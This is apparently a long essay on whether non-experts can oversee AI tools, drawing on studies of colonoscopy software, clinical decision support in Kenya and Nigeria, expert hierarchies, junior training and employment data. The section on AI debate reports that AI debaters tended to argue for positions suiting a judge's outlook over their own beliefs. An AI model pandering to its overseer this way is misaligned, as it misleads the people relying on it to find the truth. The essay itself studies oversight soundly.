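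Trattner's test takes place with the AI switched off, but an overseer works with it on, so a study of oversight would also need a session in which the AI made mistakes that the researchers knew about. In colonoscopy, for example, researchers could randomly assign experienced doctors to use detection software every day, on half of their days or never, for a year. At the beginning and end of the year, the doctors would review recorded examinations, so that no patient was at risk. They would watch some recordings without software and others with software from which the researchers had removed some correct boxes and added some wrong ones. The first set would measure how well the doctors performed unaided, and the second how often they caught the software's mistakes and how often they wrongly overrode it. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a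 related method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly.

If the doctors who used the software every day got worse on both measures, they might have lost skill or come to trust the software too much. To find out which, the researchers could give half of these doctors practice at searching without AI and offer the other half a bonus for each error they caught. If practice restored the catch rate and the bonus did not, lost skill would be the more likely cause. If the bonus restored it, the doctors must have kept the skill but stopped using it.

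Such a study would need about 390 AI errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. If each doctor sees 20 errors, that means roughly 20 doctors per group, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. If researchers relied on the errors an AI makes on its own, and it was wrong in 1% of cases, each group would have to review about 39,000 cases. Adding errors deliberately makes the study feasible, although doctors who see so many in one session may become more alert than they would be at work.

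### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

People lose skills all the time without coming to harm. A new tool may even improve the skill it seems to threaten. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Dominitz, interviewed for *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), compares detection software to a car's reversing camera. Drivers who depend on the camera may have more accidents without it, but it may also prevent accidents.

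Patient outcomes give this view some support. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) reports an analysis of US health records in which colonoscopy with AI was associated with nearly half the rate of interval cancers (those that appear between scheduled examinations) found in an earlier period. Other improvements in care since then may have contributed. But if AI prevented some of those cancers, few patients would want to give it up to preserve their doctors' skills.

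Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a doctor working alone finds 75 of every 100 growths. Software finds 90, and at first the doctor catches half of the 10 it misses, so together they find 95. After years of using the software, she catches only a quarter of what it misses, and together they find 92.5. Her patients are still much better off than without the software. Her lost skill would do serious harm only on days when the software was unavailable.

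As an overseer, however, she has become half as useful. She used to catch five growths that the software had missed, and she now catches 2.5. Having the software available every day does not prevent this, because an overseer is needed when the software is running but wrong. If the software never missed anything, her lost skill would not matter, but nobody would need her to check it either. The argument that a skill is safe to lose when the tool is always there therefore applies to someone who only has to get the task done, but not to someone whose job is to catch the tool's mistakes.

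A real tool can also help with one part of a job and not another. In the VA trial, the software did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, growths that are often flat and can also turn into cancer, so finding them still depended on the doctor's own eyes even with the AI on. A doctor who searched less carefully because of the software might find more adenomas but fewer of these lesions. The Polish researchers did not include such lesions in their detection rate, so their study cannot show whether this happened.

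Many people could also depend on the same faulty tool at once. One expert told the Science Media Centre that some people would argue that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if left unsupervised, while others would ask "who cares" if AI helps to find more cancer. A faulty software update could cause doctors to miss growths in every hospital that installs it, whereas a doctor whose skill fades misses them only in her own patients. Those hospitals would also be slower to notice the problem if none of their doctors still searched well without the software.

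## Who will need experts, and who will train them?

If AI guidance helps workers solve more problems alone, an organisation needs fewer experts to help them. But it may still need some of those experts, because workers who don't notice their mistakes don't ask for help. The supply of experts may also shrink, since AI can do much of the junior work that firms have used to train people. Young people are already faring worse in occupations exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

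### How many workers one expert can serve

An expert's time is scarce, so organisations try not to use it on problems that other people could solve. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) showed why a hierarchy is a natural way to do this. Workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and escalate the rest to specialists. On a technical support line, for example, the person who answers the phone can reset a password but passes an unusual network fault to an engineer.

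Suppose each worker handles one case a day and solves a share q of her cases alone. Each question she escalates takes up a share h of an expert's day. A team of n workers then uses n × h × (1 − q) of the expert's day, and the expert is fully occupied when this equals one:

n = 1/(h(1 − q))

If h is 0.1, the expert can answer ten questions a day. Workers who solve 80% of cases alone escalate 20%, so one expert can serve 50 of them. If AI guidance raises the share they solve alone to 95%, she can serve 200. A firm with 10,000 workers would then need 50 experts instead of 200.

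The last few percentage points have the largest effect, since raising q again from 95% to 99% would let one expert serve 1,000 workers. But total demand for experts might not fall. If the service became so cheap that customers bought four times as much, a firm where q had risen from 80% to 95% would need as many experts as before.

### Mistakes that nobody escalates

The formula relies on workers knowing when they are stuck. With AI guidance they may not know, because the AI usually gives them an answer, right or wrong.

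Suppose workers recognise only half of the 5% of cases they cannot solve. They then escalate 2.5% of cases, so the expert appears able to serve 400 workers. Each day those workers handle 400 cases, escalate ten and get another ten wrong without realising it. The expert is no busier than before and, judging by the firm's records, the workers rarely need help.

The expert could look for the missing mistakes by checking every case that workers did not escalate. If each check took 1% of her day, she could serve only about 82 workers, which is still more than the original 50 but removes most of the apparent gain. Even the remaining gain depends on her catching every mistake, which few reviewers in the experiments came close to doing.

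*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) includes a similar burden on experts in its model of a firm whose AI sometimes makes things up. Experts spend time validating each AI-guided task, and more time correcting the worker if the AI was wrong. In the model, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers once they can get expert knowledge from AI. This saves on wages, but such workers may recognise fewer of the AI's mistakes.

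Experience with AI may not be enough to teach non-experts to recognise all its mistakes. According to *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), people who use AI learn to spot surface errors, such as inconsistent formatting, but still need deep knowledge of the subject to recognise a flawed assumption.

Unguided workers miss mistakes too. If they solve 80% of cases and notice their mistakes in nine-tenths of the rest, 2% of all cases go out with unnoticed mistakes, close to the 2.5% in the example with guidance. A firm therefore cannot tell from a fall in escalations alone whether its workers are making fewer mistakes or noticing fewer of them.

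### AI as a worker or as an adviser

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to Garicano's hierarchy and find that its effect on people depends on the role firms give it. When AI is only an adviser, it answers workers' questions but cannot take on cases itself. This helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they get cheap advice and the AI does not compete for their work. Experts benefit less and may end up worse off, because the AI can replace some of their advice.

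If AI can also take on cases by itself, total output is higher, but the most knowledgeable people benefit most. They can leave the routine work to AI agents and spend their time on the cases the agents cannot solve.

The effect of such an AI also depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it moves people out of routine work and into solving problems. The best experts then help the AI agents, so the remaining human workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable people. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where researchers found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors.

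If the AI instead has expert-level knowledge, it pushes the least knowledgeable experts back into routine work. In either case, people whose knowledge matches the AI's lose income, while any gains go to people near the top or bottom of the knowledge range.

In this model, everyone can see exactly how much everyone else knows, and a case that nobody can solve produces nothing rather than a wrong answer that looks right. The model therefore leaves out the mistakes that make oversight necessary, and it probably overstates how much weak workers gain from an AI adviser. The prediction that the best experts gain also depends on some problems remaining too hard for the AI. Ide and Talamàs find that the best experts would lose if the AI could solve every problem.

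### Which part of the job goes

Most occupations combine tasks that need a lot of expertise with tasks that need little. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on which kind it removes. When a machine takes over an occupation's expert tasks, people with less training can do what is left, so more of them enter and wages fall. When it takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise.

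Their main example is two kinds of American clerk. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder work of solving problems. Inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled tasks and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson estimate these changes, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
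|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, they studied 303 US occupations over the same period. They used software that matches tasks by meaning to compare official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They then scored the expertise of each task by counting rare words in its description that point to a particular field, such as engineering or masonry, as signs of expertise. Occupations with higher scores tended to pay more.

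The results for other occupations were consistent with what happened to the clerks. In occupations that lost expert tasks, wages tended to fall and employment tended to rise relative to other occupations, and the reverse was true where simpler tasks were lost. The number of tasks had a separate effect, because employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

These are patterns in historical data, so other changes may explain some of them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge, for instance, that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done, rather than because qualified people were scarce. The data also end before generative AI.

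In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026), Autor gives ride-hailing as a more recent example of technology removing expertise while the labour remains. Taxi drivers once needed to know the city's streets. Navigation software now finds the route, so many more people can do the job, but someone still has to drive.

In Autor and Thompson's model, once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise that task required. This is nearly true of navigation, because a wrong turn wastes only a few minutes and the driver can tell that she has not arrived. It is much less true of a diagnosis or a legal analysis, where someone may need the old expertise to notice that the machine is wrong. An employer who overlooks this may hire less-expert people at lower wages, as in the model, and discover much later that the job still needed an expert.

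### The case for letting more people in

Autor is hopeful about widening access to expert work. In a 2024 essay on rebuilding middle-class jobs, he argued that AI could help people with moderate skills make some of the high-stakes decisions now left to elite professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Ide and Talamàs quote his view that AI, like a human expert, can combine formal rules with experience to support one-off decisions. If he is right, expert services could become cheaper, and more people could earn a good living providing them.

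He means workers with a foundation of relevant training, not beginners who follow instructions. The IG experiment gives his idea some support. With AI, marketers wrote articles about as good as the specialists', but technologists did not.

Training also affects whether a worker recognises the cases she can't solve and escalates them. Suppose a nurse with some training solves 90% of cases with AI and recognises four-fifths of the rest. She escalates 8% and gets 2% wrong without realising it. An untrained worker who solves 95% but never recognises a problem gets 5% wrong. An employer who cares about safety should prefer the nurse, even though the untrained worker solves more cases and needs none of the expert's time.

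### Why firms may stop training juniors

In many professions, the simple work that juniors do has paid for their training as experts. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour while the associate learns.

Without that income, a firm has little reason to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the employee as soon as she has them. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem long before AI. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm may have to pay for training that later benefits a competitor.

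Suppose that when AI does the junior work, training a lawyer costs a firm $100,000 more than she brings in. After training, she earns whichever firm employs her $300,000 more than she costs. Training her is worthwhile for the profession as a whole. But if she has only a one in four chance of staying, the firm that trained her can expect to get back $75,000, an expected loss of $25,000.

A firm that stops training experts can save money and hire people other firms have trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be nobody to hire. The savings are immediate, but the shortage may take ten years to appear, and it will affect firms that kept training as well as those that stopped.

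Juniors could in principle pay for their own training, and a shortage of experts would make this more attractive by raising experts' pay. But many juniors cannot afford it. According to Kellogg Insight, economic models of apprenticeship assume that the apprentice lacks the money to pay the master and cannot simply promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for training.

### When an apprenticeship is still worth it

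In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask when this exchange survives AI. AI has two opposing effects on training, which Rayo described to Kellogg Insight as "a race between the two". It makes apprentices less valuable by doing the simple work they would have done, but it can also make graduates more productive, which makes training more profitable.

The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the value of what a graduate produces with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships.

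For example, if AI alone produces work worth $100,000 a year and a graduate using it produces $300,000, the ratio is 3 and the apprenticeship is safe. If AI improves until it produces $150,000 alone while the graduate's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the apprenticeship is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The graduate would have to produce more than about $408,000 to restore that guarantee.

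A simplified calculation suggests where e comes from. Suppose an apprentice works for nothing and can leave at any time to sell the skills she has so far. To keep her, the master must teach her just fast enough that staying is worth more than leaving. If people discount future income at a yearly rate r, her output must grow at that rate. At the start of T years of training, her output is therefore e^(−rT) times a graduate's, and the present value of all her unpaid work is T × e^(−rT) times a graduate's yearly output.

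This value is greatest when T = 1/r, or ten years if r is 10%. The apprentice then starts at 1/e of a graduate's output, or about 37%. If AI alone can produce more than that, nobody will pay for her work at the start. The master has to bring her above the AI's level straight away, which leaves him less to teach and fewer years of unpaid work in return.

Real employers pay their juniors, and some juniors stay loyal to the firms that trained them, so 2.72 is not an exact limit for law firms or hospitals. The more useful result is that the same AI can threaten training in one profession and strengthen it in another, depending on how far a fully trained person using AI can outperform the AI alone. The model also measures the value of training by the master's profit. It may therefore undervalue an expert who mainly prevents rare disasters, because an employer may not notice her worth until one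 happens.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms have begun to cut back on juniors, the change should show in employment records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the share of their work that language models could affect and divided them into five groups.

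Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

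The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It was flat or rising in occupations where they use it more to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge that people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. If this explanation is right, firms still want experts but are hiring fewer of the people who might become experts.

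The researchers caution that their figures do not prove AI was the cause. More and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a sample of firms with longer records, that adjustment reduced the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 17.9 percentage points to 9.1.

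The education result is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' job prospects, in which case estimates without an adjustment for education overstate AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge graduates bring, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

### Could remote work be the cause?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think economists have blamed AI too soon for the fall in early-career workers' share of new hires. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that in all four countries that share had fallen about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

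The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, such as software development and management consulting, so Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI and remote work together. In separate estimates, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

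Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring juniors, because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their code. The timing also fits, since the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

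Temple University (2026) describes a separate study of American workers with similar results. In it, Mask found that new workers in occupations where remote work is common earned about 1.8% less per hour than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

But remote work explains only a small part of the gap in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the gap fell from 17.9 points to 15.2. When they also adjusted for education and exposure to interest rates, the gap fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

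The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. One followed the number of young people employed in the United States, while the other followed the junior share of new hires in four countries. The payroll data also run to mid-2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's results stop in 2025. The gap widened during those extra months, so AI may have had little effect on junior hiring at first and a larger one later. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

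The two causes may also have worked together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work made routine office tasks easier to hand to AI, because it separated them from the rest of a junior worker's job and put them in machine-readable form.

The remedy depends on the cause. If juniors are losing out because nobody sits near them, firms can improve how they supervise and teach people remotely, or bring them into the office more often. In another study that Lambert and Schindler cite, one office day a month raised remote workers' productivity and increased their contact with managers. If AI now does the work that paid for training, more time in the office will not bring that income back, and someone else will have to pay for the training.

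A profession could train far fewer juniors today and still have enough experts later if guidance really lets one expert serve four times as many workers. But if much of the fall in escalations comes from workers no longer noticing mistakes, employers will underestimate how many experts they need and train too few.

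## What would let a non-expert oversee AI reliably?

No arrangement tested so far has enabled non-experts to reliably catch an AI system's mistakes. Some arrangements still get good results by giving the checking to an automated test, a second AI or an expert on call. Others try to improve how the non-expert reviews the AI's work, but there is little evidence that this helps them catch a larger share of mistakes.

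### Narrowing the task until a machine can check it

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best when the damage is found early. In autonomous screening, ordinary clinic staff photograph each eye. A program checks whether the photographs are clear enough to read and, if not, prompts staff to retake them. It then recommends either seeing a specialist or returning later for another screening, without a doctor reading the photographs first. The FDA authorised the first such program, IDx-DR, in 2018, after a trial in which staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures and expert graders assessed the same patients separately.

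The staff member doesn't need to know what a damaged retina looks like. The program determines whether a picture is good enough, as the heart-scan software did when it recorded automatically. She can follow either result without interpreting it.

But the machine test covers only the photograph, so the staff member is in the loop for the photograph and not for the diagnosis. If the program tells a patient she is healthy, nobody checks that result, and the clinic relies instead on a trial that measured how often such results are right.

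Some tasks allow a stronger test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which proposes how people and AI systems should hand work to each other, points out that a program can verify a mathematical proof or formally check code. A person can then accept the result without trusting whoever produced it, though she still has to know that the proof answers her question. Open-ended research has no such test, so it requires either trust or expensive oversight. Eye screening falls between the two, because the result for one patient is hard to verify but a trial can measure the error rate across many.

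Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the program is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. It refers 90 patients from each group, so specialists examine 180 people instead of 1,000. They will discover the 90 needless referrals, but the program also clears ten sick patients, and those mistakes may go unnoticed until the patients' sight gets worse. If a specialist examined 100 of the 820 cleared patients at random, she would find only about one of the ten. A clinic would have to combine such checks over many patients to notice that its program had begun to miss more disease.

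The program also looks only for the disease it was built to find, so it may clear a patient with another eye disease that a specialist would have noticed. Few jobs can be reduced to a single yes-or-no question. An employer could not reduce work on the articles at IG to one without first defining a good article in terms a machine can measure.

### Letting the AI check the person

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check the clinician's work.

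*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the patient's record so far to a model whenever a clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means that the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts her, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

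The clinician doesn't have to realise that she needs help, which non-experts often fail to do. Clinicians had to press a button to use Penda's first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. Outside physicians then rated a sample of the records without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the study's figures, the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors.

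At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left a red one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among their colleagues. The first drafts of those who saw the warnings also triggered fewer red warnings as the study went on, so they may have learned from the tool, though they may also have learned what to write to avoid the warnings.

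*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether patients benefited, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction probably because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial could not rule out a modest one.

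Experts did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the staff who built the system and coached its users. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to send a child to a specialist, who confirmed a diagnosis she would otherwise have missed.

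Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Since so few of the warnings were bad, most of the unjustified responses must have been to good advice.

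AI Consult can also miss a clinician's mistakes. In the earlier study, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last rating of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last rating of the treatment was green. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these may be differences of opinion. Even so, a clinician who takes a green rating to mean the decision is correct will be wrong fairly often.

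Part of the difficulty is that the model receives only what the clinician has written down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics that exposed this problem. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and judged both versions without knowing which was which.

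The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about the better-looking records at Penda. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was not the whole problem.

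The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. The researchers had trained the health workers to remember that the advice could be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. The workers followed about a third of it, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought them closer to the physician. An AI that checks a health worker's decisions can catch some of her mistakes, but she still has to recognize when its advice is wrong, which these workers mostly could not do.

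### Giving the reviewer a second AI

A person who could not find a mistake herself may recognise it when someone points it out, and AI debate and critique both rely on this. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either system chooses between the answers. In critique, a second AI only looks for faults in the first one's work. For example, the circular models of which employees would leave a company used the same columns to define leavers and to predict them. A critic could have pointed this out, and a novice could then have checked it by comparing the two lists of columns.

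Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out that evidence.

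Debate's advantage over consultancy may be smaller in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen makes consultancy artificially weak. Many of the experiments also asked about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so a debater could help by quoting the right passage. Debate's advantage was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge has to follow an argument. A lay reviewer of a diagnosis or a data analysis is usually closer to this situation, because she can often see the evidence but doesn't know what it means.

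*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the newest experiment with human judges, found that their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.61% afterwards, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers took care that judges did not already know the answers, so the debate probably caused the improvement. This is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong in about 42% of cases, far too often for someone whose job is to stop errors. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.56% to 58.43%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Weaker AI models did not improve when they acted as judges, so an organisation cannot assume that it could save money by replacing the lay judge with a cheap model.

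Persuasion can also work against the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that when debaters speak in turn, the second one has a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which helps only if their beliefs are right. They also tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's described outlook over those that matched their own beliefs, so a judge with a strong prejudice might hear a good defense of it.

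The person may also make mistakes in following the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the human as a checker with two measurable weaknesses. A check may pass a false claim even when she does it properly, and she may do it wrongly. Suppose the first happens 30% of the time and the second 20%, and she rejects a claim as soon as it fails one check. A false claim then passes a single check at most 50% of the time, so she catches at least 87.5% of false claims with three independent checks. But if she rejects a true claim whenever she makes a mistake in checking it, she also rejects about 49% of the AI's true claims.

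The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. If the two AIs learned from similar data, the critic may make the same mistake as the first AI and so miss it. Two of the novices who built circular models did so despite asking AI to check AI's work. A critic from a different company may share fewer of the first AI's errors, but someone would have to measure the overlap on cases with known answers. Debate at least requires one AI to oppose the other, although an AI that finds no flaw in a wrong answer may oppose it with a bad argument.

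### Making the reviewer decide first

An organisation can change the reviewer's task instead of adding a machine. Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to do this, drawn from research on automation and on how people use computers, but do not test them.

One proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record that someone can examine later. Other proposals are to ask her what evidence would change her mind, to let her choose whether to see the AI's answer at all, and to make an agent stop for explicit verification before it does anything with serious consequences.

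Deciding before seeing the AI's advice will help a reviewer only if her own judgement is reasonably good. The Nigerian health workers wrote a complete plan before they saw the AI's comments, and they still could not tell good advice from bad. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so we cannot rule out that deciding first helped a little, but it was clearly not enough.

A related design shows users the evidence before the verdict or makes them do some checking. Trattner describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a misleading AI assistant less when they had a way to verify its claims, whether or not they had to use it. Trusting a misleading assistant less is good, but to judge whether the design makes for good oversight, we would also need to know how much people trusted an accurate one.

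All of this takes time, and organisations usually buy AI to save time. At IG, an outline and an article together took an average of 45 minutes with AI and 150 without. If staff had to write the outline themselves before using AI for the article, the total would be about 85 minutes, and the company would lose 40 of the 105 minutes it had saved. People may also dislike the extra work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance.

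An organisation can limit the burden of these steps by adding them only where the AI is likely to be wrong or a mistake would be hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues point out that sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, so it makes sense to interrupt the user only before the email is sent.

### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer begins to miss them, her employer can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. Planted errors show how reliable a non-expert's approval is, though they don't make her more knowledgeable.

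Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases and an employer adds 20 cases with planted errors. The reviewer has 2% more work but encounters 30 errors instead of ten, which may keep her more alert because people tend to miss rare targets. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to distinguish her from a reviewer who catches 20%.

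Someone has to remove every planted error before it takes effect. This is easy in a draft report, but an error missed in a live prescription could harm a patient. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's own, because a reviewer tested on misspelt names and impossible dates will get good at finding those instead. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the results to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well without doing the job better.

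### Practice and feedback

Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This helps maintain a skill, so it suits experts better than non-experts, who have to acquire the skill first.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether feedback could help people learn while using AI. In the trial, 704 British adults practised on ten fraction problems and then attempted six more alone. One group practised without AI. The other four groups had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request.

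Two of those four groups received "metacognitive" feedback, or feedback about their own thinking. After each practice problem, they saw a message describing how they had used the assistant and what that had meant for their practice, and suggesting something to notice about their understanding next time. The message did not include an instruction to use the assistant less. The researchers also tested a reward of points that were not worth money. A right answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer.

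People who received feedback asked the assistant for complete answers less often. They then solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for AI users without feedback. The feedback raised the odds of a right answer by an estimated 51%, but the 95% interval ranged from a 2% decrease to more than a doubling. The result was statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for an improvement rather than a change in either direction. The reward had no detectable effect on either outcome, although people who could earn it used the assistant less.

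The people who had practised without AI solved 65%, so feedback seems to have brought AI users only to the same level. Everyone took the final test straight after practising, so the trial cannot show whether the gain would last. Participants also did not have to find an AI's mistakes. Such feedback might help a learner become a competent reviewer over months of work, but testing that would require a separate trial.

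### Calling a remote expert

A non-expert who cannot judge an output can escalate it to a specialist. Remote escalation is attractive because one specialist can serve many distant clinics, and the non-expert only has to recognise that she cannot judge the output herself.

Deciding when to refer a patient is also difficult, and a health worker can refer too many or too few. The health workers in Nigeria said that, outside the study, they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. This may have been sensible, since many of the patients were beyond their usual scope, but it would leave few patients for them to handle alone. Suppose a health worker sees 30 patients a day and a remote physician can take 48 calls a day. At a referral rate of 77%, the physician can support two health workers. At 10%, the physician can support 16, but this works only if the health workers refer the right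 patients.

Junior staff may also keep quiet when they have doubts. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in experience or status so wide that people stop speaking up. A fixed rule, such as calling the physician about every infant with a fever, makes speaking up less awkward because the worker doesn't have to admit she is unsure.

Non-experts also need an expert who is available when they call for help. Agweyu and colleagues report about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The places that most need guided non-experts therefore have the fewest experts to support them. If firms elsewhere stop training juniors because AI does their work, experts could become scarce there too.

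### Six questions about a human in the loop

Anyone who hears that there is a human in the loop can ask six questions about that human. The table applies them to a clinical officer using AI Consult and to the hiring manager in the ICO's case study, who barely glanced at the candidates a tool had marked red.

| Requirement | Question | Clinical officer | Hiring manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can she recognise a wrong output without help? | Partly, as she has clinical training but often makes errors | Probably, if he knows the job |
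| Information | Can she see evidence beyond the AI's output? | Yes, because the patient is in the room | Yes, but he seldom reads low scorers' answers |
| Time | Can she examine every case properly? | Perhaps, in a typical visit of 11 minutes | He does not take it |
| Authority | Can she reject the output? | Yes | Yes |
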